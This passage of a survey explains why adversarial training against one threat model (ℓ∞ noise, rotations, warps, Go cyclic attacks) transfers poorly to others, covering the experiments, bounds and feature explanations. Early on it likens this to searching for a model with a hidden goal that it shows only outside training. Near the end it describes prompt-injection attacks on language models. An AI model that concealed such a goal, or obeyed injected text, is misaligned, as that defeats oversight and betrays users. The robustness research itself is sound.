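# Why Adversarial Robustness Fails to Generalize Between Threat Models

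## Threat models, adversarial training and the gap between them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. The standard remedy is to train the model on altered images, which helps against the kind of alteration used in training but often does little against other kinds. Explanations for this gap draw on the features that models learn, proofs about what any model could resist, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

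In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) took a classifier trained to resist faint noise and tested it on rotated pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tried 31 angles per picture, up to 30 degrees, and counted the picture as wrong if the classifier failed at any of them. The classifier got 80.21% of the unaltered pictures right and 20.98% of the rotated ones. When the attacker could also shift the picture by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 6.02%. A classifier without noise training scored 24.71% and 2.80% on the same two tests, so the noise training had made little difference. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise training lowered accuracy under combined rotations and shifts from 26.02% to 1.20%.

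Developers face the same problem when they search for inputs that would make a model act on a hidden goal, one it does not act on in training but would in some other circumstances. The search covers only the kinds of input its designers thought to include, and training the model to behave well on the inputs found may not change its behaviour on others.

### Threat models and the size of a change

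A threat model specifies which altered versions of each input an attacker may use. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) represents it as a function N that maps every input x to a set N(x), which always contains x. The perturbation set consists of the changes that turn x into the members of N(x).

Researchers usually limit the size of a change, measured with one of three norms. For example, an attack might change an image of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.2. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.5. If a second attack changes only one pixel, by 0.5, all three norms equal 0.5. An ℓ1 limit of 0.5 therefore allows both changes, while an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 allows only the first.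 All the changes within a given limit, usually written ε, form a "ball" around the image. With three pixels, the ℓ2 ball is round, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron.

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and with that many numbers the norms differ much more. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses the limits common for this dataset. The ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, so an attacker may change every number by about 3% of its range. Changing all of them by that much gives an ℓ1 size of 96.38, far above the ℓ1 limit of 12. But the ℓ1 limit lets an attacker switch 12 numbers from one extreme to the other, changing each by about 32 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

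Researchers don't expect real attackers to keep their changes within a norm bound. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that the perturbations of interest are "natural" or imperceptible ones, and that researchers use simpler sets partly because the training procedure needs an explicit set. Some mismatch between the perturbations in training and those in use is therefore almost unavoidable.

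Security researchers often mean more by "threat model". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the attacker's goals and knowledge as well as capabilities. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody could say what counts as a failure. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, the paper argues, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 does not break it, although the attack may well show that the defence has limited practical use. By that standard, the rotated photographs did not disprove any claimed robustness.

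### Training on the worst case

A model's adversarial risk is its average loss when an attacker replaces each input with the allowed version that gives the highest loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the error rate under attack, and robust accuracy is one minus that rate.

Adversarial training tries to make this risk small. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the developer looks for the model parameters θ that solve

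min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the perturbation set, y the correct label, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images which that attack produces. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent: start from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball, take seven small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Then update the model on the result, and repeat.

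If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no allowed attack can fool the model, but this guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S. Even inside S, measured accuracy depends on the attack, because a seven-step attack does not always find the perturbation with the highest loss. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack may lower it.

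### Two parts of the gap

Dai and colleagues call the threat model available in training the source, S, and the one the attacker uses afterwards the target, T. Write R(f, T) for the adversarial risk of a model f under T over all the data it might ever meet, and R̂(f, S) for its risk under S on the training examples, which is the only quantity the developer can compute during training. The distance between the two splits into a pair of terms:

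R(f, T) − R̂(f, S) = [R(f, T) − R(f, S)] + [R(f, S) − R̂(f, S)]

The second bracket is the sample generalization gap. It exists because the training set is finite, and it would remain even if the attacker kept to S. The gap can be large. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ∞ noise and on rotations with shifts, then attacked it with the same two types of perturbation. Under these attacks, its accuracy was 100% on training images and 65.7% on test images.

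The first bracket is the threat-model generalization gap, and more data of the same kind need not shrink it. One of the networks that Dai and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ noise kept 47.47% accuracy under that noise on CIFAR-10. Once the attacker could choose between noise and a slight smooth warping of the image, it kept 4.38%. Both figures come from test images, so the 43 points between them belong to the change of threat model. (Dai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this term, based on how far a model's internal features move under attack.)

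### Nested, overlapping and nearly disjoint sets

How much a developer can infer about T from S depends first on whether S contains T. If the source allows everything that the target allows, then R(f, T) ≤ R(f, S) for any model, data or training method, because the worst case over a subset cannot exceed the worst case over the full set. Dai and colleagues call such a target a foreseen adversary.

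Low risk under the source threat model S does not imply low risk under the target T if T allows images that S does not. If a classifier makes no errors under S, we can change its answers on the extra images. As long as none of those images is in the source set of another photograph, the classifier's risk under S stays zero, but it now fails under T. Trained networks do not necessarily behave this badly, but their risk under S cannot rule it out.

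The simplest nested sets are balls of different radius in the same norm. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at several radii. At or below the training radius, accuracy matched or exceeded the figure at that radius, as it must. Above it, this guarantee no longer held, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger radii. A developer who does not know the attacker's radius can try to cover a range of radii. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tests one way to do this. It compares separate CIFAR-10 models, each trained at one radius, with a single network that trains on many radii and takes the assumed radius as a setting. In every comparison, the single network had higher average accuracy across a range of test radii.

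Balls in different norms can also be nested, but at the usual limits they are not. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 ball would need a radius of at least 96.38 to contain the ℓ∞ ball, and at most 8/255 to fit inside it. The usual ℓ1 radius is 12, so the two balls overlap, but each contains perturbations that the other does not.

Overlap between threat models gives partial guarantees, often smaller than one would hope. Croce and Hein calculate the ℓ2 robustness guaranteed for a CIFAR-10 model that resists every perturbation in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two has a radius of about 0.22, less than half the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. If the model's decision boundary is flat and misses both balls, it must also miss their convex hull, which raises the guaranteed radius to about 0.61. Neural networks' decision boundaries are only piecewise flat,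 so Croce and Hein treat the larger figure as a rule of thumb for them.

Overlap can also produce a negative gap. One network in the same paper, trained on ℓ∞ noise, scored 48.1% against ℓ∞ attacks and 59.8% against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, because that ℓ2 limit was the milder test for it. Dai and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling an adversary unforeseen only when the target contains all of the source and more. Their experiments add the new attack to the old one instead of replacing it.

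Some perturbation sets overlap, but attacks rarely produce examples in the overlap. Every sufficiently small change lies in both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ ball, but attackers make changes as large as the limit allows. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, attacked normally trained networks in both norms, and no adversarial example from either attack lay in the other norm's ball. Rotation is a more extreme case because it moves the edges in a picture, which can turn single pixels from dark to light. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore excludes almost every rotated version that a person would still recognise at once.

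### Coverage failure and robustness trade-off

When a model fails outside its source threat model, the right response depends on the cause. In a coverage failure, the model is weak to an attack because training did not include it, but a model that resists both this attack and the one used in training may exist. Broader training can fix this kind of failure. In a robustness trade-off, the weakness remains because no model can resist both attacks as well as separate models resist each. Broader training then only shifts weakness from one attack to the other, and the developer has to decide which attack matters more.

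The natural test is to train a network on both attacks and compare it with networks trained on only one. Croce and Hein took their ℓ∞-trained network, which had 7.7% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, and trained it for three more passes through the data on a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose to 48.7%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. So nearly all of the original weakness came from leaving ℓ1 attacks out of training. The ℓ∞ loss of about four points could reflect a trade-off or just the short training.

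Tramèr and Boneh ran the same kind of test on noise and rotation, with a gentler ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Robust accuracies are in per cent:

| Trained on | ℓ∞ noise | Rotations and shifts | Whichever works, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| The worse of the two for each image | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

The last column is the strictest test because the attacker can choose a different method for each picture. Without any trade-off, one model could at best match the weaker of the two specialists in that column, at 71.0%. The jointly trained model reached 65.7%. Most of the failure with rotated photographs therefore seems to come from leaving rotations out of training, but this doesn't explain the remaining gap of about five points.

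Extending coverage is simple in principle. Montasser and colleagues note that a developer with a perfect attack for each of several perturbation sets (one that always finds a misclassified version of an input if the set contains one) can build a perfect attack for their union by running each in turn. This works only for sets that somebody has thought of and can search, and many current models don't cover even those. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, had worst-case accuracy across several norms that was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy.

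A trade-off is harder to establish, because in the strict sense it is a claim about every possible model and so requires a proof. The five missing points in the table might reflect finite data, given that the jointly trained model had fitted its training images perfectly, or they might reflect a weak training method. Interference during training doesn't prove a trade-off either. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model and measures how training against one attack changes its resistance to others, across 21 attacks. The losses outweigh the gains, and most of the training on "semantic" attacks, such as natural corruptions of the image, lowered resistance to norm-bounded noise. But a model can lose one skill while it gains another even if some better model has both.

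## How far robustness carries over to attacks not trained on

Training a model against one attack usually gives it some resistance to others, but the amount varies widely. In some experiments, the training left a model weaker against a new attack than a model with no defence. Researchers have measured this transfer on images of handwritten digits, on photographs, and on programs that play the board game Go.

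### Handwritten digits

In 2018 the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ noise was the most successful defence on record. Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested it that year against three kinds of attack in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The first could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, as in training. The second could make changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, and the third could change up to 12 pixels by any amount. The table gives accuracies in per cent, each under the strongest of many attacks of that kind.

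| Network | ℓ∞, up to 0.3 | ℓ2, up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ noise | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Undefended, pixels rounded to black or white | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| One generative model per digit | 8 | 80 | 78 |

Some robustness carried over to ℓ2 attacks, where accuracy rose from 8% to 35%. But the ℓ∞-trained network was easier to fool than the undefended one when an attacker changed a few pixels. For the median digit, the attacker had to change 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the undefended network.

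The row with rounded pixels suggests why. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5. Rounding alone, without adversarial training, gave 64% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but did not improve accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞-trained network can reach low training loss with a similar threshold, which fails when an attacker can flip a pixel between black and white.

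Uneven robustness is not peculiar to adversarial training. The last row is a model that Schott and colleagues built themselves. It has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model reproduces the image best. It trained on no attacks and was strong against two of the three kinds, but ℓ∞ attacks reduced it to 8%. (A version with rounded pixels had the opposite profile, with 77% under ℓ∞ attacks and 39% under ℓ2.)

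The ℓ2 weakness of the ℓ∞-trained network had gone unnoticed because the earlier attacks were poor. Mądry and colleagues had reported that fooling the network took a median ℓ2 change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues used an attack that relies on the network's decisions rather than its gradients, and the median fell to 1.4. A model can therefore seem robust in a new norm just because nobody has yet attacked it well in that norm.

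### Warps, fog and snow

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used full-size photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They trained networks on five types of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, noise in the compressed JPEG form of the image, and elastic warping, which shifts pixels as if the image were on a stretched rubber sheet. They tested each network against 32 combinations of attack type and size.

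Training on strong warps generally raised accuracy against strong warps and lowered it against all other attacks. Training on ℓ2 noise worked better. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

Testing a new attack at many strengths matters because a weak version makes transfer look better than it is. In a follow-up experiment, an ℓ2-trained network seemed to withstand small warps well but failed on large ones. The experiment is part of ImageNet-UA, a test suite that Kang, Sun and colleagues built to measure robustness to attacks the developer did not foresee (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). Its six attacks are ℓ1 noise, warping, JPEG noise, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and simulated fog and snow. For the last two, the attacker chooses the pattern of the fog or the direction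 of the snowflakes.

For each attack, the suite compares a model with specialists trained on that attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the specialists' best accuracies at those sizes)

A score of 100 therefore means that the model is as robust to the attack as if it had trained on it. The table shows some of the 48 networks, with the attack sizes used in training given on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

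| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score on the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 noise, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2 noise, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Training on noise raised the mean score against fog, snow and warps from 14.0 to as much as 50.7. That was still well below the specialist models, each of which scored above 80 on the attack it was trained on. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise together took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 noise alone and raised the best mean score only to 50.9.

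Stronger ℓ∞ training eventually lowered the mean score on the six test attacks, which fell by more than 10 points between sizes 4 and 32 while the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose by 16. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen steady improvement over most of that range. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, but this probably does not explain the lower mean score, even though a network that misreads more clean photographs will misread more foggy ones. The strongest ℓ2 training, shown in the last row of the table, reduced clean accuracy even more and kept a mean score of 50.5.

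Robustness sometimes improved without training on adversarial examples. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on clean images.

### Pretrained networks and matched attack sizes

Results look better for networks pretrained on a large image collection before robust training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such networks across two training losses, three ways of adapting the network to a new task and six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 trained configurations. It trains all of them on ℓ∞ noise of size 4/255, which was also the ℓ∞ size with the best mean score in ImageNet-UA. It then tests them on twelve attacks, four in each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and on eleven kinds of ordinary damage such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

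On two of the datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite pictures, the best configuration stayed above 80% accuracy in all five test categories (clean images, attacks under the three norms, and ordinary damage). The networks also ranked similarly across categories, with a mean rank correlation of 0.795 over the 80 configurations with the most thorough training. The correlation was higher among large networks (0.850) than among small ones (0.611).

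A high correlation shows that networks which do well against one kind of perturbation tend to do well against others, but not that they stay as accurate. If every network's accuracy were 40 points lower under ℓ1 attacks than under another attack, the correlation between the two would still be perfect. The best configuration overall averaged about 66% across all datasets and categories, including clean images. The study is evidence that robustness can carry over more widely than it did for the MNIST network, but it doesn't rule out a large gap in accuracy between kinds of attack.

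Changing an attack's size has a similar effect to changing its type. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* trains networks at five ℓ∞ sizes on three datasets and tests each network at all five. At nearly every test size, the network trained at that size was the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, when tested at 1/255, the network trained at 1/255 was 86.8% accurate and the one trained at 8/255 was 80.3% accurate. When tested at 8/255, the same two networks were 20.5% and 43.1% accurate.

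Only one of these shortfalls arose from missing training coverage: the network trained at 1/255 was not trained on the larger changes. The network trained at 8/255 had the smaller changes in its perturbation set but still scored 6.5 points below the specialist at 1/255, so widening the set lowered accuracy at the smaller size. The paper's single network for all attack sizes avoided most of this loss on CIFAR-10. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the larger version of that network reached only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

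### Go programs trained against winning attacks

Go is a useful comparison because its rules force no trade-off between resisting one attack and resisting another. The two players have exactly opposed interests and both see the whole board, so a single optimal strategy exists that secures the best available result against every opponent. A program that resists one attack but loses to another has not found such a strategy, possibly because its network is too small to represent one.

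*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker is a program trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small fraction of the games started from positions where the attack was under way. Over the next six months the original attacker's win rate fell sharply.

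Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence against other attacks. The original attacker never beat the defended program. But after they trained it further against that program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, it won 92% of games with only a slight variant of its old strategy. Another attacker found a quite different strategy, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones at a spot where a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched a moderate number of positions per move, and fewer when it searched more.

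Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race in which the defender trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games against it even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, a very high level of search. Every attacker used some form of ring. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to counter, but the defender's training against one did not carry over smoothly to the next.

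The defence did make attacks harder. A fresh attacker, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at a search of 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. A Go program built on a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, lost 78% of games to a version of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, as one would expect if the failure is one of coverage.

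*GPT-Red* (2026), a later experiment with language models, had a more encouraging result. It trains a model against an attacker that improves alongside it and uses prompt injections, which are pieces of text that try to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. As training went on, the defender's robustness rose almost steadily on prompt-injection tests outside the training set. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender but worse against others, so training against an improving defender seems to have produced more varied attacks. This is consistent with the Go result. The final Go defender also beat every attacker in its training and failed only when a new attacker trained specifically against it, which is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks.

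### A bound on the gap

These experiments don't say in advance how large the gap will be for a new pair of threat models. Dai and colleagues derive an upper limit for the case where the target T contains the source S. They split a model f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. They then define the variation of h under a threat model N as

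V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. The bound is

R(f, T) − R(f, S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the class scores can change as the features change, and ρ how fast the loss can change as the scores change.

To prove the bound, let x₁ and x₂ be the versions of an image x with the highest loss in T(x) and S(x), respectively. The gap for this image is the difference between the two losses. That difference is at most ρ times the distance between the scores, which is at most σ times the distance between the features. Because T contains S, both versions lie in T(x), so their features are no further apart than those of the most distant pair in T(x). Averaging over images gives the bound.

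A model whose features barely move under the target attack therefore has a small gap, but a small gap does not imply that the features barely move. If T and S are the same, the gap is zero but the right-hand side usually is not. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which replaces the variation with the feature distance from each image in T(x) to the nearest image in S(x). This distance is zero when the two sets are the same. A target can therefore be much larger than the source in pixels and still leave the gap small, if its extra images have features close to those of images in the source.

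### The expansion function

Both versions contain T, which the developer does not have. To get around this, Dai and colleagues assume a link between movement under the two threat models. An expansion function s is an increasing function that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every feature extractor h that training could produce. If such a function exists, the gap is at most ρ · σ · s(V(h, S)). The developer can then shrink this limit by reducing the variation under S, which is measurable, without knowing anything about T.

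An expansion function may not exist, and the developer cannot check whether it does because the condition involves the unknown target. Dai and colleagues give the example of a source set S that contains only the unaltered image. V(h, S) is then zero for every h, while V(h, T) may be large, so no function s can connect them. A richer source set does not help if the model is flexible enough, because its features, like a classifier's answers, can change just outside S(x). Assuming that an expansion function exists therefore means assuming that training produces certain kinds of features.

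A single linear feature, h(x) = w·x, shows what the assumption involves. A change δ moves this feature by w·δ. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the attacker does best by changing the image in the direction of w, and the range from lowest to highest value is 2ε‖w‖₂. In an ℓ∞ ball, the attacker changes every number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the range is 2ε‖w‖₁. For an image of d numbers, the two norms of w satisfy

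‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖w‖₂

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55. Here are two features with the same ℓ2 norm of 1, at the usual attack limits:

| Feature | Range, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | Range, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: one weight of 1, the rest 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Spread out: all 3,072 weights about 0.018 | 1.00 | 3.48 |

A developer who measures only movement under ℓ2 attacks cannot tell these features apart, but under ℓ∞ attacks the spread-out feature moves 55 times as far as the concentrated one. An expansion function exists in this simple setting. With an ℓ2 source, an ℓ∞ target and these limits, s(v) = 3.48v covers the worst case. With an ℓ∞ source and an ℓ2 target, the worst case is the concentrated feature, whose range grows by a factor of about 16.

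The example also offers a possible reason why ℓ∞ training left the MNIST network so vulnerable to changes to a few pixels. For a linear feature, resisting ℓ∞ attacks means keeping ‖w‖₁ small, which limits the total absolute weight but not how it is spread across pixels. An attacker who can change only one pixel does far more damage when the weight is concentrated on a few of them. Real networks are not linear, so this is only an analogy.

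Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists for any set of linear features between balls in these norms, provided there is a limit to how much more the features together stretch some input directions than others. For random linear features, with an ℓ2 source of size 0.01 and an ℓ∞ target of size 0.05, they measured a slope that rose from about 21 for inputs of 25 numbers to about 39 for inputs of 100. The √d argument allows at most 25 and 50, so ordinary features come close to the worst case.

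Whether neural networks have an expansion function is an open question. For each source attack, Dai and colleagues measured the variation in 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, they could always draw a straight line of fairly small slope above all the points. But they needed the target attack to draw the line, and a line that lies above the points for 315 similar networks may not lie above the point for a network trained differently.

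The fitted lines also predicted the loss poorly. One ℓ2-trained network had a loss of 0.64 on its source, and the bound put its loss under ℓ∞ attacks at no more than 18.52. The measured loss was 2.65. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of only 2.30, so the bound was almost uninformative. For an ℓ∞-trained network, the predicted loss was higher for ℓ∞ noise of twice the training size than for warping, but the measured losses were 2.44 for the noise and 5.13 for the warping. In one case the measured loss slightly exceeded the bound, at 1.93 against 1.91, which can happen because the slope is an estimate.

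### What has widened coverage

Loose as it is, the bound led Dai and colleagues to a training method that helps. Variation regularization adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

A penalty with strength λ pushes the network to give similar outputs for all allowed versions of an image, including those it already classifies correctly. The source set stays the same, so any improvement under a wider target set comes from the training method rather than from training on different attacks.

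On CIFAR-10, a network trained on ℓ2 noise had 0.8% accuracy when the attacker could also use a slight warp. Training with the penalty raised this to 34.4%. Accuracy under ℓ2 noise alone barely changed, and accuracy on clean images fell by about three points. For ℓ∞-trained networks, the penalty raised accuracy under noise or warping by less, from 4.4% to 18.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by more, from 82.8% to 72.9%. When the attacker could choose among all the attacks in the test, which also included larger noise and changes of colour, both networks trained with the penalty had only about 12% accuracy.

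The other approach is to choose a better source set. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced perceptual adversarial training, which measures the size of a change by how far it moves the internal activations of a separate neural network. This distance matches human judgements of similarity more closely than the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm does, and a single ball under it can contain noise, warps and colour changes. The paper presents the method as the first known form of adversarial training that generalizes to unforeseen threat models without refusing to classify some inputs.

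Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual attack is stronger than all the attacks in the tests and contains a large part of them. On that view the other attacks were mostly foreseen, and the method succeeds by covering more. They trained networks at two perceptual distances, with and without variation regularization, and took the results for the larger distance without regularization from the original work. Accuracies are in per cent:

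| Distance in training | Variation regularization | Clean images | Warping | Worst of ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring | Strong perceptual attack, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1.0 | No | 71.6 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 72.5 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

Enlarging the source set by doubling the distance in training raised accuracy under the worst of the four attacks from 2.1% to 27.8%. Adding regularization after that raised it by one more point. In this order, the larger source set accounts for nearly all of the gain, but regularization alone at the smaller distance reached 24.9%, so the gains from the two methods largely overlap. The larger source set lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 points, while regularization at the smaller distance lowered it by 1.5. Regularization also lowered accuracy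 against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise by about seven points each, but raised accuracy against warping by 39.

The last column shows that including an attack in the perturbation set is not always enough to make a network resist it, which complicates the idea that a larger source set works by covering more attacks. A network trained at distance 1.0 has every change up to distance 0.5 in its perturbation set, so this attack was foreseen, but without regularization the network kept only 9.8% accuracy. Perceptual training uses a faster version of the strong attack to produce its images, and that version may miss the worst ones. The network may also have become robust on its training images without becoming robust on new ones.

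## Predictive features that small changes can reverse

Robustness may transfer unevenly between attacks because networks rely on patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but can be reversed by a small change. Training against one attack would then stop a network from using the patterns that this attack can reverse, but leave it using others that a different attack can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed and tested this idea for a single type of attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Applying it across different attacks requires further steps, which have less evidence to support them.

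### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label.
- A useful feature is robustly useful if E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] is also above zero, so that it still tends to match the label after an attacker has done the most damage that the perturbation set Δ allows.
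- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push this second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Robust and non-robust features both lower the loss in ordinary training, so the model learns to use both. Adversarial training discourages the model from using non-robust features, because the loss rises when the attacker reverses them.

The definition contains Δ, so no feature is robust in itself. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, makes the dependence explicit for linear features. (This was one of several comments on the paper that the online journal Distill published with replies.) If f(x) is a weighted sum a·x divided by its standard deviation s, then

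usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / s

where ε is the attack limit and ‖a‖* is the "dual" of the attacker's norm. The dual is the ℓ1 norm of the weights for an ℓ∞ attacker, the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 attacker, and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker. Only the second term depends on the attacker.

This is why an ℓ∞ attacker could move the spread-out feature in the earlier example so much further than the concentrated one. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 12 can instead move the concentrated feature further. Before scaling, this attacker can lower the spread-out feature by only 0.22 but the concentrated one by 1, because the concentrated feature depends on a single pixel value, which the attacker can move across its whole range.

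### Training on rebuilt images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can edit such features out of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They then gave the altered image x's label. The features that the robust network uses match this label, while other features should still come from the unrelated starting image and therefore not predict the label.

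They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested them on real CIFAR-10 images. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, real images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

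The network in the third row became fairly robust without training on any attacks. The fourth row shows that this robustness depends on which network acts as the filter, and that rebuilding the images is not enough by itself.

Still, much of the original robustness was lost. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found a larger loss. Against attacks of size 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images had 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training and 83.2% after adversarial training. At 8/255, it had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

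Non-robust features seem to have come back. Using the new network as a filter to rebuild the images a second time produced results that looked like those from an ordinary network. Robust features seem to be partly made up of non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust parts from images that were meant to exclude them. The experiment shows that the data affect robustness, but not that a dataset can keep a network from learning non-robust features.

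### Training on images that look mislabelled

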